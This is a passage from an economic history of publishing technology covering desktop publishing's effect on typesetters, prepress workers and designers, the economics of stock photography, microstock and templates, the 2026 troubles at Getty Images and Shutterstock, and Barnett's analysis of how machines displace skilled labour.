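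Letters were hard to draw well at the lower resolution. Suppose the two upright strokes of an *n* should each be 3.5 dots wide at 300 dots per inch. The printer cannot make half a dot, so one stroke might come out three dots wide and the other four, which is a third thicker. At 1,200 dots per inch the same stroke is 14 dots wide, and a one-dot error hardly shows. *The Apple Macintosh and LaserWriter* explains that Adobe adjusted the strokes slightly so that letters would look the same from both kinds of machine.

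### One newspaper page, with and without a typesetter

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) describes how pages were made before desktop publishing. A designer drew the layout and sent it to typesetters, who set the text and pasted it up. The designer then marked any changes and sent the page back to be redone, and each round added time and cost.

*For $10,000, you can put a type shop on your desk top*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in September 1986, described how Susan Ovans produced the Hull Newsweekly, a small Massachusetts paper, on a Macintosh. The table compares her method with the older one.

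| Step | With a typesetting shop | At the Hull Newsweekly |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the text | Writer, then typesetter again | Once, on the computer |
| Choosing typefaces | Designer, in notes to the typesetter | Editor, on the screen |
| Assembling the page | Paste-up worker | Editor, on the screen |
| Making changes | Designer marks them, typesetter resets the text | Editor, on the screen |
| Preparing photographs | Separately, by hand or camera | Still separately |
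| Printing the copies | Printing firm | Printing firm |

The computer, software and laser printer together cost about $10,000. The Monitor called the savings in money and time extraordinary, but it did not compare how long the same page took by each method. Its best figures come from Software International, a company that had been sending out 15,000 to 20,000 pages of manuals a year for typesetting. The company began typesetting them itself in January 1986 and had recovered its costs by August. At that volume, a company with only one $10,000 system would have needed to save about a dollar a page to recover its cost in the same time. A club that published 100 pages a year would have needed to save $50 a page to recover that cost in two years.

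Advertising agencies also spent heavily on typesetting. A large New York agency saved $100,000 in its first year of desktop publishing, according to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not*. Part of such savings came from proofs. *Desktop Publishing* (1986), a handbook for new users, noted that laser-printed proofs could replace expensive ones from a phototypesetter, and that this saving alone might eventually pay for the system.

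These figures measure savings on bills and leave out the hours that editors and office staff spent on layout instead. Bessen makes a general point about self-service that applies here: moving work from a specialist to a customer can increase the total labour. One of his examples is airline passengers who print their own tickets. Licko and VanderLans (1989), who ran the Californian design magazine Emigre, observed that designers often spent the time they saved on looking at more versions of the design.

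Besides cutting typesetting bills, desktop publishing made some new publications possible. The Monitor listed new magazines for hot-air balloonists, lawyers and musicians, and said that the cost of professional typesetting would have ruled out such special-interest titles a few years earlier. It also quoted an analyst who warned that there was "a lot of hype" and that some products could not do what they promised. Her firm put sales of desktop publishing equipment at $55 million in 1985 and expected nearly $1 billion by 1990.

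### From prepress shops to design studios

The shops that lost this business did prepress, the work of preparing finished text and pictures for the printing press. In *Desktop Publishing's Legacy*, an article for the trade site WhatTheyThink, Webb (2008) used government data to estimate that employment at independent American prepress shops fell 64%, from 70,000 people in 1987 to 25,000 in 2008.

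The estimate leaves out prepress workers at newspapers and printing firms. It also counts a job as lost if a publisher bought computers and hired the typesetter who used to do its work. Desktop publishing was not the only cause. WhatTheyThink's *Number of Employees per US Commercial Printing Establishment* also lists digital printing and direct-to-plate systems, which make a printing plate from a computer file without film.

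Webb reported that design firms had grown from 52,000 employees to 73,000 over the same period, and freelance designers from about 4,000 to 90,000. The total nearly tripled, but most of the increase is in freelancers, and 4,000 looks too low for 1987. As Webb noted, graphic design did not have its own industry code then, and many designers called themselves illustrators. The count of employees is probably more reliable, and it rose by 21,000, or 40%. Prepress shops lost 45,000 jobs, so design made up for the loss only if many of the freelancers were new designers rather than ones missed in the earlier count.

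Printing lost 230,000 workers in ten years, while publishing, design and advertising gained about 250,000 over twenty. Webb also thought this curious, but the comparison is misleading because the periods differ. Over the full twenty years, employment in commercial printing showed little net change. It rose to almost 830,000 in 1998 and then fell back below 600,000, so it was growing during the first decade of desktop publishing.

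Many typesetters learned computer skills and became desktop publishers, according to Bessen, who wrote WYSIWYG publishing software in the 1980s. He recalled this in Boston University's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020) but gave no numbers.

Lewis's 1995 interviews with film strippers show how employers chose who would work on computers. A catalogue printer with 700 workers retrained its strippers in order of seniority, because managers did not want to end up with 55-year-olds who had nothing to do. Another firm picked ten people who already knew something about computers, and some of those it passed over resented the choice. At the firm that dismissed many of its strippers, the production manager hired younger people with computer skills and put a few experienced strippers beside them. One man with 25 years at his company bought his own computer and practised for hours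 at home, afraid that if he failed, the company would give up on retraining people like him.

Unions could offer less training than they had to Linotype operators, for whom local branches bought machines to practise on. A shop steward told Lewis that the unions used to run printing schools but could not keep up with so many different programs.

Customers forced much of the change by sending in their work on disks. One chief executive called it the first business decision over which the company had no real control. This is evidence, at least for these firms, against Braverman's theory that managers bring in technology to gain control over skilled workers.

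The customers' files also created work. Before making film, somebody had to check each file for problems, a job called preflighting. Strippers who stayed at their light tables spent much of their time repairing pages made on a computer, and several found this duller than their old work. They knew techniques that customers did not, such as trapping (overlapping neighbouring colours slightly so that no white gap shows if the press prints them out of alignment). One stripper said a person off the street could now learn to run the software but "wouldn't know why" the steps mattered. The strippers Lewis quotes still had jobs, so his study probably understates how much the change hurt the trade.

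### More designers, but little more pay

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, found that the median designer's pay had stagnated for 30 years, while the top tenth had pulled well ahead and earned six-figure salaries or high hourly fees.

He blamed the pace of technical change. The web and then smartphones followed page layout, and each required new skills. Design schools still taught mainly print. Employers were reluctant to pay for training that might soon be out of date or that workers might take to a competitor. Designers also hesitated to learn new skills because they could not tell which would last. The most talented taught themselves and built reputations that employers would pay for, while the median designer still worked mainly in print.

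Another explanation is that the software let more people become designers. If many of the newcomers did simple layout for modest pay, the median could stay flat even if every established designer earned more. Researchers could test this by following the same people's pay over time, or by comparing web designers with print designers of similar experience. Bessen's 30-year period also includes many changes unrelated to desktop publishing.

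The loss of simple jobs may have widened the gap too. Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, quoted a comment that flyers, menus, price lists and wedding invitations had been most designers' main source of income until unskilled people with computers took them over. The comment is a recollection without figures, and Webb's numbers suggest that designers as a group gained more work than they lost. But the least skilled designers probably relied most on such jobs.

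Bessen (2016) found a similar pattern across American occupations between 1980 and 2013. Occupations that used computers more grew faster, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of use. Some of that growth came at the expense of other occupations in the same industry, as when designers replaced typesetters. After he allowed for this, the gain was about 0.45% a year. Heavier computer use was also associated with wider pay gaps within an occupation. These correlations do not prove that computers caused either result.

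### The short life of the "desktop publisher"

For a time, laying out pages on a computer was a promising occupation of its own. In 2000, the US government's career handbook ranked it among the ten occupations expected to grow fastest over the coming decade, according to Bright Hub's *Where Are the Desktop Publishing Jobs*. Beginners could start as assistants and learn from an experienced colleague. By the end of the decade, the same handbook projected that jobs would fall by 23% between 2008 and 2018.

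The fall turned out to be much larger. An edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers* archived in 2012 gives 22,600 jobs. The bureau counted 4,600 in 2025, 80% fewer, and expects a further 14% decline by 2035.

The work itself disappeared much more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2008) had already explained that people in other occupations were learning to do it, and its current page lists graphic designers, web designers and editors. Online publishing has also reduced the number of printed pages. Desktop publishers usually have a two-year college degree, but their on-the-job training takes only about a month, so an editor or designer can learn the essentials fairly quickly. Compositors had once limited competition with a seven-year apprenticeship, but desktop publishers had no comparable protection.

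Employment statistics understate how much typesetting people still do, because editors who spend a day a week arranging pages and office managers who lay out the staff newsletter are not counted as typesetters.

### Too many typefaces

Even enthusiasts admitted that many of the new pages looked bad. Licko and VanderLans wrote that the thought of Helvetica in bold, italic, outline and shadow at once had driven many designers back to their T-squares and rubber cement. They were promoting the Macintosh, so their complaint is more credible than a typesetter's would be.

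An untrained user's mistakes could make a page harder to use as well as uglier. Readers take a change of type as a signal, for example that a line is a heading or that a date is important. If a rowing club puts six typefaces in a notice, the club's members cannot tell which changes mean something. Typesetting shops charged for their work, which discouraged customers from using so many typefaces, but Macintosh users could add any installed typeface to a page at no extra cost.

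The Italian designer Massimo Vignelli, who had persuaded many large American companies to use Helvetica, said in a 1991 debate that the computer gave people who knew nothing about type a "license to kill" (reprinted in Lasky, 2010, *Massimo Vignelli vs. Ed Benguiat (Sort Of)*). He did not object to distorting letters if the designer understood them, and he thought his opponent, Ed Benguiat, who had drawn hundreds of typefaces, could do whatever he liked with type. The same year, Vignelli exhibited work in only four typefaces to show that good design depended more on structure than on the choice of typeface, according to Museo Bodoniano's *A Few Basic Typefaces*.

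Vignelli argued that professionals could live with bad type because they recognised it, but a five-year-old who grew up surrounded by it would never learn that it was bad. If he was right, poor pages did lasting harm by lowering the standard people used to judge later ones. Lasky noted in 2010 that the child would by then be 24, and doubted that she knew less about type than a professional of the previous generation. Neither had evidence, but researchers could look for it by asking people who grew up before and after the Macintosh to rank the same pages, then comparing their rankings with those of trained typographers.

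Seybold considered laser printing a significant improvement on the best office typewriters and printers, so even a badly designed newsletter might have been easier to read than the typed sheet it replaced.

### The designers' quarrel

Much of the 1990s argument about ugly pages was about trained designers rather than amateurs. Steven Heller, an American design critic, attacked highly trained designers in *Cult of the ugly* (1993), an essay for the British design magazine Eye. His main example was Output, eight loose pages of type fragments and random words by students at the Cranbrook Academy of Art in Michigan. He defined ugly design as layering clashing forms in a way that confuses the message.

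By this definition, a rough-looking design could still be good. Heller praised Art Chantry's posters for Seattle punk bands, which reused crude pictures from industrial catalogues, because they suited their purpose. He objected to a conference booklet by the Chicago firm Segura because its crowded pages often made basic information hard to follow. He also worried that experiments that were reasonable in a graduate school would become a fashion, and that designers who did not understand the reasons for them would copy the look.

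His opponents gave several replies. McCoy (1993) wrote in *Shedding paradigms* that beauty had not been a goal of high culture in the twentieth century, and gave Picasso and Duchamp as examples. This is a fair answer to a complaint about looks, but it does not address whether readers can find the information they need, such as the time of a conference session.

Licko and VanderLans had already made a more practical case for the computer. One person could now write, edit, design and illustrate a publication, so small magazines could serve readers whom large publishers ignored. A designer could draw a typeface for a single job. They also defended the jagged letters of early screens and printers, arguing that visible dots were no more intrusive than the texture of oil paint and looked strange only because they were new. But they agreed with the traditionalists that designers needed to understand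 the fundamentals well to choose among so many options.

In *Fallout*, VanderLans (1994) turned the criticism on the design establishment. He argued that an experimental poster reached a few people once, while Print and the AIGA Journal, America's two leading design magazines, looked bland and amateurish year after year. He thought the slanted capitals in the Journal's logo were impossible to space evenly. His example shows that conventional design could also be badly executed, and execution was the traditionalists' own standard.

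Rick Poynor, who edited the magazine that had published Heller's essay, reviewed the dispute in Eye (1994). He noticed that hardly anyone except Carlos Segura himself had defended the conference booklet, although it was central to Heller's argument. The experimental designers said that words like "good" and "ugly" were too simple, yet they clearly had some standard, which they never explained, for deciding which work deserved a defence. Poynor also criticised Heller for treating commercial clients as the final judges of what designers should do.

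The two sides judged design partly by different standards. Heller cared most about how well a design served its purpose, and the Emigre designers about originality. Reader tests could have settled part of the dispute, for example by timing how long people took to find a room number in Segura's booklet and in a plain one. Heller reported no such test, and neither did VanderLans in his reply.

Neither style displaced the other, and the computer made both easier to produce. From the mid-1990s many designers returned to a cleaner, more modernist look, according to Print's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, but the experimental styles remained available.

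### Fewer decisions for beginners

Software caused some of the early bad pages. Seybold complained in 1987 that PageMaker had only recently gained automatic hyphenation. He also said that many programmers had never heard of kerning, which narrows the gap between pairs of letters such as *A* and *V*. Other programs measured the widths of letters too coarsely. He wanted them to work in steps no larger than an eighteenth of an em, the unit the Monotype had used, in small type.

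The lack of hyphenation did the most damage in narrow columns. In the 32-letter column from the TeX example, a line might begin "Members may enter the championships", with the last word too long to fit. A program that cannot hyphenate has to stop after "the" and spread 11 extra letters' worth of space over three gaps, making each almost five letters wide. A program that can divide the word as "champion-ships" needs gaps of only one and a quarter letters. A beginner could do little about this except divide words by hand, and any later change to the text might put those hyphens in the wrong place.

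Cheaper memory helped solve the problem, because an ordinary computer could then store a hyphenation dictionary and accurate tables of letter widths. Brown (2022), in *Out of Sorts*, observes that typesetters used to make decisions about spacing and hyphenation that programs such as Microsoft Word now make in the background.

Programs also came with better defaults, the settings that apply when the user does not choose any. With sensible margins, type sizes and line spacing, a beginner who changed nothing got a readable page. Templates stored a whole layout, so a club secretary only had to replace the words. Both prevented errors by leaving untrained people fewer decisions, but they also made pages look more alike, since thousands of people kept the same settings.

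Formal training mainly helped people who did layout for a living. All four technical colleges that Lewis visited taught desktop publishing, and at one the printing programme's advisory committee said most of the older prepress teaching was no longer necessary. A club secretary with one newsletter a month was unlikely to enrol, so software defaults probably helped amateurs more than courses did.

Good defaults improve how a document looks more than how well it serves its purpose. A program can space a notice of a race perfectly even if the club secretary has left out the date. It is also hard to say how much the average beginner's work improved, because that would require comparing ordinary newsletters and office documents from, say, 1986 and 1996. Clubs, churches and companies have probably kept enough of them to make the comparison possible.

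## Stock images, clip art and templates

Desktop publishing let office workers lay out a page, but they still needed pictures. Most clubs and small firms could not afford to hire an illustrator or photographer, so they used ready-made stock images.

Stock images, clip art and templates save buyers money because many buyers share the cost of one picture or template instead of each ordering their own. Unlike the earlier inventions, they do not make any craft faster. A Linotype cut the time for setting a page to a sixth, but a photographer takes as long over a stock picture as over a commissioned one.

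### How sharing the cost works

Suppose a photographer spends $600 on a picture of a rowing crew, counting a day's work, boat hire and fees for the rowers. A client who commissions the picture must cover the full $600. If 100 clients share the cost, each pays $6, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to make.

Photographers usually sell stock images through an agency, which keeps part of each fee. The number of sales needed to recover the cost is

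sales needed = cost of the picture ÷ (price × photographer's share)

The table applies this to the $600 picture, with prices and shares that were typical of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Client pays | Photographer gets | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | $600 | $600 | 1 |
| Traditional agency, half to the photographer | $200 | $100 | 6 |
| Cheap website, a fifth to the photographer | $1 | 20 cents | 3,000 |

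Unsold pictures make it harder to recover costs. If only one picture in ten finds buyers, it has to pay for the other nine, and at a dollar a licence it needs 30,000 sales. The American Marketing Association's *What do your stock photos say about you* complains that photographers aren't paid for the work of guessing what buyers will want.

Amateurs could profit from prices that would ruin a studio. A club member who photographs a race for fun has no $600 cost to recover. If uploading the picture takes $6 worth of time, 30 sales at 20 cents each will cover it. Hyperallergic's *Stop Talking Shit About Stock Photography* defends the agency Getty Images' programme for licensing photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, on the grounds that most of them had been earning nothing.

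### From picture agencies to royalty-free discs

The designer Abbott Miller traced the history of the trade in *Pictures for rent* (Eye, 1994). Underwood and Underwood, an American firm, began by selling pairs of photographs that looked three-dimensional through a viewer. By 1896 it was also supplying newspapers and magazines, which could now print photographs as halftones. In 1920 the firm H. Armstrong Roberts issued the first agency catalogue. Until then, agencies had searched their files when a client asked for a picture.

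For decades, stock images mostly supplemented commissioned work. According to an article from Cambridge Wireless (2018), clients once commissioned nearly all their photography and went to a stock library only when a shot, such as Mount Fuji at dusk, would have cost too much. In the mid-1970s the American agency Comstock began to specialise in advertising photographs that no client had ordered. It told photographers to illustrate ideas instead of particular things. Miller doubts that this approach was new, since many agency pictures from the 1930s look just as general.

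A change in American copyright law in 1978 gave freelance photographers ownership of their pictures, so they could sell leftover pictures from an assignment. Film still limited how often they could sell each picture. Agencies sent out original colour transparencies, and most suffered damage after five trips to a printer. In the example above, five sales at $100 each would not recover the $600. In 1985 Kodak introduced a film for making high-quality duplicates, and a typical international agency was soon sending about 125 copies of a picture to partners in more than 15 countries. The photographer Lester Lefkowitz sold one photograph over 250 times.

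Agencies priced a photograph by how the client would use it, an arrangement known as rights-managed licensing. A client paid more to print the photograph larger, in more copies or in more countries, and could pay extra to keep competitors from using it. The same photograph might cost a national advertiser many times what it cost a small magazine.

Clip art was cheaper and simpler. It began as printed artwork that designers cut out and pasted onto layouts. Buyers paid once for a book and could then use the drawings without asking permission. Some of these books reprinted wood engravings from the trade that the halftone had destroyed. Jim Harter's *Animals* (1979) had 1,419 pictures, mostly from the nineteenth century and out of copyright. At $14 a copy, each picture would have cost about a cent. Clip art on disk reached the Macintosh in 1984, and Microsoft later supplied it with Word. Microsoft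 closed its online clip art library in 2014, when most people were searching the web for pictures.

In the early 1990s companies such as PhotoDisc in Seattle began to sell photographs on similar terms. A disc with a hundred or more pictures cost a few hundred dollars, or a few dollars a picture. The pictures came with a "royalty-free" licence. *What You Need to Know About Business Use of Third-Party Photos*, from the law firm Bricker Graydon, explains that the buyer of such a licence pays once for broad but non-exclusive rights. Agencies no longer had to track how clients used each picture, but they could not promise a client that competitors would not use it too.

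### A dollar a picture

iStockphoto started in Calgary in 2000 as a free exchange where designers shared pictures. It soon began to charge, and became the first large seller of microstock, stock images sold online at very low prices and largely made by amateurs and part-timers. According to *Crowdsourcing Markets*, buyers paid at least $12 for ten credits, and a picture cost between 1 and 15 credits depending on its size and resolution. That made the range $1.20 to $18, although a competing picture library complained in fotoLibra's *Why do stock photos look like stock photos?* that the advertised price of $1 was all that buyers remembered.

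iStockphoto had more than 1.7 million pictures from 36,000 members, an average of about 47 each. It ran with about forty staff, by its own account in Selling Stock's *Monetizing The Crowd In A Web 2.0 World*, because users supplied the pictures and did some of the work of managing them.

*The Rise of Crowdsourcing* (Howe, 2006) describes how a professional photographer lost a sale to iStockphoto. In 2004 the National Health Museum in Washington wanted pictures of sick people for a display about pandemics. Mark Harmel, a freelance photographer in California, offered it about four at a discount, for $100 to $150 each. The museum turned him down and bought 56 from iStockphoto for about $1 each.

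Harmel lost up to $600, but at most four of the museum's 56 pictures replaced his. The museum would almost certainly not have bought the other 52 at his prices, since they would have cost at least $5,200. Counting every cheap download as a lost sale would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm to professionals. The museum also gained more than the small sum it spent would suggest, because it got fourteen times as many pictures for about a tenth of the price.

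Getty Images, one of the largest agencies, bought iStockphoto for $50 million in February 2006. Its chief executive, Jonathan Klein, told Howe that if something was going to take sales from Getty's business, he would rather Getty owned it.

Photographers also received a smaller share of these lower prices. Traditional agencies had commonly paid them half the fee. iStockphoto paid most contributors 20%, and paid up to 40% to those who agreed to sell their pictures only through the site.

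The programmer Jon Oringer founded Shutterstock in New York in 2003 and sold pictures by subscription. Around 2010, its main plan cost $249 a month and allowed 25 downloads a day. A customer who used the whole allowance paid 33 cents a picture, while one who downloaded ten pictures a month paid almost $25 each. Shutterstock paid new contributors 25 cents per download, so it needed most customers to use only part of their allowance. In 2020 it switched to paying contributors a percentage, with a minimum of ten cents.

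Other sites, including Unsplash, gave photographs away. Getty bought Unsplash in 2021.

### What happened to photographers

Harmel's accounts show how quickly the value of a stock image could fall. In 2000 he earned about $69,000 from 100 pictures, and in 2005 he earned $59,000 from more than 1,000. His income per picture fell by more than 90%, from about $690 to less than $59. These figures come from one photographer, and his later pictures may have been less saleable than the first hundred. Royalty-free discs had also been lowering prices before microstock became important.

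Employment figures show no such collapse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the United States had about 130,000 photographers' jobs in the early 2000s and about 150,000 in the early 2020s, an increase roughly in line with the population. More than half of these photographers were self-employed. The totals do not show how many had lost corporate clients and turned to weddings, or how many worked only at weekends.

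The American Society of News Editors counted 6,171 photographers, artists and videographers on newspaper staffs in 2000 and 3,493 in 2012, a fall of 43%. The number of reporters, whom stock images cannot replace, fell by 32% over the same period. If the decline of print alone would have cut both groups equally, it explains about three-quarters of the 43% fall. The rest could be due to agency pictures, reporters with camera phones, or editors who thought photographs less essential than text.

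The effect of digital cameras is harder to separate from that of stock images. Digital cameras made each extra exposure almost free and showed the result at once, so amateurs could practise more cheaply and learn faster. Microstock sites depended on the pictures these amateurs took. Digital cameras also brought wedding photographers new competitors, but no stock library has pictures of a particular couple's wedding. So if corporate photographers' pay fell further than wedding photographers' after 2000, stock images would be a likely reason. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

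Designers' own accounts may be an unreliable guide to how much commissioned work stock images replaced. *Made in their image* (Eye, 2006) counted 48 credited library pictures in one issue of The Times of London and suggested that advertisements and uncredited pictures would triple the total. Yet most of the designers Eye asked insisted they never used stock.

### Templates and logo contests

A template also spreads the cost of a whole layout across many users. If a designer charges $600 for a poster template and 10,000 people use it, the design costs six cents per user. Canva, an Australian company that launched its website in 2013, offers many templates free and others by subscription. Users edit them in a web browser. The company reported more than 240 million monthly users in August 2025.

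That number is a poor measure of how many designers lost work. Many users are making a school presentation or a birthday invitation, and would otherwise have used a word processor or made nothing. Canva's total includes both rowing clubs that used to pay a designer for a regatta poster and clubs that used to write the date on a sheet of paper, but designers lost clients only in the first group.

Resale works badly for logos, because a logo has to identify one organisation. Canva does not let customers register a logo as a trade mark if it includes pictures from the site's library. Cheap logos came instead from contests on sites such as 99designs, which started in Melbourne in 2008. The client describes the job and offers a prize, many designers submit finished designs, and usually only the winner is paid. For some years the cheapest logo contest on 99designs cost $299 and attracted about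 30 designs. If each design took two hours, the designers worked 60 hours in total for an average of less than $5 an hour, before the site took its share.

Contests therefore lower the client's price without reducing the total work designers do. They probably increase that work, since 29 of the 30 designs go unused. Professional associations have long objected to this kind of speculative work, although it lets beginners without a reputation find clients.

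Contests can still produce original designs. In *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), the economist Daniel Gross measured how similar successive entries in logo contests were. More competition made designers more likely to try a new idea instead of adjusting an earlier one, but when competition became very strong, they stopped submitting.

### How libraries select pictures

Reviewers at the larger microstock sites first check pictures for blur, visible brand names and missing permission from the people shown. These checks improve execution, but a sharp, well-lit picture can still be dull. Some libraries are stricter. A curator who reviewed Stills, a library for designers that opened in 2023, reports in Disegno's *Stock Creep* that it accepts fewer than one in 200 of the photographers who apply. It might publish 200 of every 1,000 pictures submitted by those it accepts.

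Buyers also have to find the picture. The New York Public Library's picture collection, which opened in 1915, could usually file a print under only one subject. When a librarian found a second copy of a picture of a urinating cow in the "Cow" folder, he moved it to "Urination", a subject readers often asked for. A digital picture can have dozens of keywords, but somebody has to choose them well, because a good photograph with the wrong keywords will probably never sell. On Stills, a search for "friendship" returned one picture, of a fern, while "friend" returned 50 pictures of people together.

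When a site moves popular pictures up its search results, they also become more popular because more buyers see them. The printing firm UPrinting advises customers to look past the first few pages of results because most designers stop there. It gives no data for this, but Grace Kim, a designer who tested Stills for Disegno, described something similar. She usually spends three or four hours finding about 30 pictures at the start of a project, and she had begun to recognise the same pictures on sites other than Stills.

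Because libraries review and rank pictures, the ones buyers see are likely to be better executed than the average submission. Review and ranking can also make a library with millions of pictures look much less varied than it is.

### Why stock pictures look alike

Paul Frosh, a communications professor who has studied the stock image industry since the 1990s, thinks its business model explains why its pictures are so generic. *The image factory* (Frosh, 2003) put the industry's share of the images that define consumer culture at about 70%, though any such figure depends on which images one counts.

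Frosh's argument starts from resale. A picture earns more if many clients can use it for different purposes, so photographers leave out details that would tie it to one place, date or product. A rowing crew in plain shirts can stand for teamwork in a bank's annual report or reliability in an insurer's advertisement. If the shirts carry the club's name, the picture is more useful to the club but nearly useless to everyone else. His article *Inside the image factory* (2001) bases its analysis on two of the trade's own terms, "success" and "meaning". A successful picture sells repeatedly, so its meaning must be loose enough for each client to adapt. Agencies then ask photographers for more pictures like the successful ones, which reinforces the style.

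Miller gives several examples that fit this account. Lefkowitz's best-selling picture, of two meshing gears, appeared on the covers of both an accounting journal and a law journal. In 1920s Germany, photographers working without a commission had reason to avoid political subjects, because they could sell a neutral picture to both liberal and conservative magazines. Stock photographers represented modern Japan with a geisha buying a Coca-Cola from a vending machine. Mayes (2007), an executive at a stock agency, joked in *Stock Photography* that agencies had more variety in their licences than in their pictures.

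Resale can also make a picture less useful to its buyers. Adweek's *The Problem with Stock Art* mentions a photograph that appeared in advertisements for both a bank and Viagra. The bank could no longer rely on the picture to make its advertisement distinctive, even though the picture's quality had not changed.

Frosh's explanation fits expensive staged pictures, which need many sales to recover their cost, better than pictures that cost a library almost nothing to keep. The New York library's users borrowed one sixteenth-century drawing of beggars for a history of crutches, a handbag design and a lecture on public health. The drawing is very specific, and each user wanted a different detail. A large online library can likewise keep a photograph that sells twice a year, if the photographer didn't spend $600 on it. Microstock therefore pushed professionals towards safe subjects but also gave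 buyers access to odd pictures that no agency would have commissioned.

Some agencies have sold distinctive pictures. Photonica, which opened in Tokyo in 1987, offered unusual colours and recognisable personal styles. It did well enough that a larger competitor brought out an imitation catalogue called "Photo Haiku". Miller's account suggests that some buyers wanted specific pictures, but that agencies quickly turned a successful exception into another standard style.

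The main argument in favour of stock images is that they help people who had no good pictures before. Kim licenses them for clients who cannot afford a photo shoot, and the museum in Washington could illustrate its whole display with them. *Crowdsourcing Markets* conceded that iStockphoto's pictures might not match Getty's, but said they would be good enough for an office newsletter. A competent picture of someone else's crew is better for a rowing club than an empty space, even if a thousand other clubs have the same picture.

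Frosh was concerned with all the images the public sees, while a client cares about one page. Stock images can improve each page and still make the pages as a whole more repetitive. Researchers could test this with the same comparison of old and new newsletters that would test the effects of desktop publishing, if they also counted repeated pictures. The case for stock is weaker for large companies that could have paid for a photographer, because they gave up originality to save money they could afford to spend.

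### The agencies in late 2026

Getty Images and Shutterstock announced a $3.7 billion merger in January 2025. American regulators cleared it, according to *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions* (Dina, 2026). The British competition authority would approve it only if Shutterstock sold its editorial business, which supplies pictures of news, sport and celebrities. Getty refused, and *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* (Ray, 2026) reported the end of the deal on 1 July 2026.

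On 21 October Getty filed for bankruptcy protection under a plan it had already agreed with its lenders. The plan would remove over a third of its $1.46 billion debt, cancel all existing shares and give the company to members of the Getty family and affiliates of the investment firm Koch Equity Development (Rijo, 2026, *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*). At a hearing on 14 December, a court will decide whether the plan goes ahead. Getty is still operating, and it told photographers to expect October's royalties by the end of that month, according to *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware* (Schrader, 2026).

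Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that mentions both heavy debt and competition from AI-generated pictures. Stout's *Getty Images Chapter 11* puts more weight on debt and the cost of the failed merger, and Getty's accounts support that view. Its annual net interest expense rose from $131 million to $156 million and then $198 million. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $229.1 million, only 2.5% less than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026). At that quarterly rate, interest would take about 22% of revenue.

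Sales of the most generic pictures came under the most pressure. Getty's management reported continued weakness at iStock (formerly iStockphoto) but growth among large corporate customers. Stout adds that revenue from editorial pictures was rising. A photograph of a particular match or film premiere has few substitutes, because only photographers who were there could have taken one.

Shutterstock's sales fell much faster, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), which covers the third quarter of 2026. More than half of the fall came from the division that includes the sale of pictures for training AI models. Revenue from ordinary content fell 19%, to $158.1 million, and paid downloads fell from 111.7 million to 90.9 million. Content revenue per download was about $1.74, almost the same as a year earlier, so content revenue fell mainly because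 of fewer downloads, not lower prices. The company also lost 16% of its subscribers in a year, leaving 890,000. Its net loss of $197.8 million includes a non-cash write-down of $203.3 million in the value of businesses it had bought.

Oringer returned as Shutterstock's chief executive on 28 October, six years after leaving the post, and the company is reviewing its strategy, according to AiSeek's *Shutterstock appoints founder Jon Oringer CEO and Hichame Assi president and COO* (2026).

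## Why some of these trades grew and others disappeared

Photographers' jobs kept pace with the population after the price of a stock picture fell to about a dollar, while most wood engravers lost their work to the halftone. Compositors gained jobs under the Linotype and lost them under phototypesetting, although each technology let one person do roughly the work of four. The outcome therefore depends on how much more people buy when the work gets cheaper and which old skills the new tool still requires, as well as on how much labour the tool saves.

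### Five factors

Barnett compared the Linotype with three machines from other trades: the stone-planer, which cut and shaped building stone; the semi-automatic bottle machine, which at first made only wide-mouthed bottles and jars; and the Owens machine, which made bottles automatically. He asked how far each caused "displacement of skill", by which he meant losing the chance to sell a skill at the price it would have fetched without the machine. A bottle-blower who stayed at the factory as a labourer had still suffered it. By this definition, a trade can grow while many of its members suffer displacement.

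Barnett named five factors that determine how much skill a machine displaces, including how quickly it is introduced. Earlier economists had assumed that machines spread slowly enough for a trade to adjust by taking on fewer young people. Barnett found that manufacturers adopted a machine quickly if anyone could buy or lease it. The stone-planer took about seven years to spread, and the Linotype no more than ten.

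Another of his factors is the mobility of displaced workers. He doubted that a slow introduction would help unless they could move. Employers usually converted a whole plant at once, which left it with too many skilled workers while plants elsewhere went on training apprentices. A displaced man might live in the wrong town, know only one branch of the trade, or be too old to learn the machine. When much of the remaining hand-cutting of stone moved to the quarries, too few city stonecutters followed it, so newcomers entered the trade while experienced men were losing their jobs.

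When a machine lowers prices, demand can rise and make up for some of the lost work. But of the four machines Barnett studied, the Linotype was the only one where he could trace a considerable rise in output to lower costs. The price of Indiana's Bedford limestone in Chicago fell by 39% between the late 1880s and 1913, from $1.85 to about $1.12 a cubic foot, yet American builders used no more cut stone, because concrete and terracotta were competing with it. Bottle production doubled between 1905 and 1914, but sales of the kinds made on the Owens machine had been growing just as fast before it arrived. Barnett thought the growth came mainly from a new preference for food packed in glass, which people considered more sanitary.

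The labour saved per unit varied widely. One worker on a Linotype or a semi-automatic bottle machine replaced four hand workers. One worker could replace eight on the stone-planer and eighteen on the latest Owens machines.

The remaining factor is how useful the old skill is on the new machine. A machine costs its owner about the same each day however much it produces, so a fast operator is worth high wages if the output depends on the operator, as it did with the Linotype. The Owens bottle machine ran at its own speed, and in 1905 a bottle-blower earned three or four times as much as a labourer, so manufacturers hired labourers to tend it. By 1917 a blower earned only twice as much. When simpler automatic bottle machines spread in the following years, many employers paid a little extra to hire displaced operators, although their skill was not much use there either. What happened to skilled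 workers therefore depended partly on the pay of unskilled ones.

Barnett thought that mechanical factors mattered most, specifically how much labour a machine saves and how quickly it takes over a trade's products. These factors can have very large effects, while demand and workers' mobility rarely respond on the same scale. His worst cases support this view. By 1915 the planer and other new tools had probably displaced half of American stonecutters, and the number of skilled bottle workers fell from 9,000 in 1905 to 4,000 in 1917. But he had only four cases, and compositors fared very differently on two occasions when machines saved similar amounts of labour, which suggests that demand and the usefulness of old skills can matter just as much.

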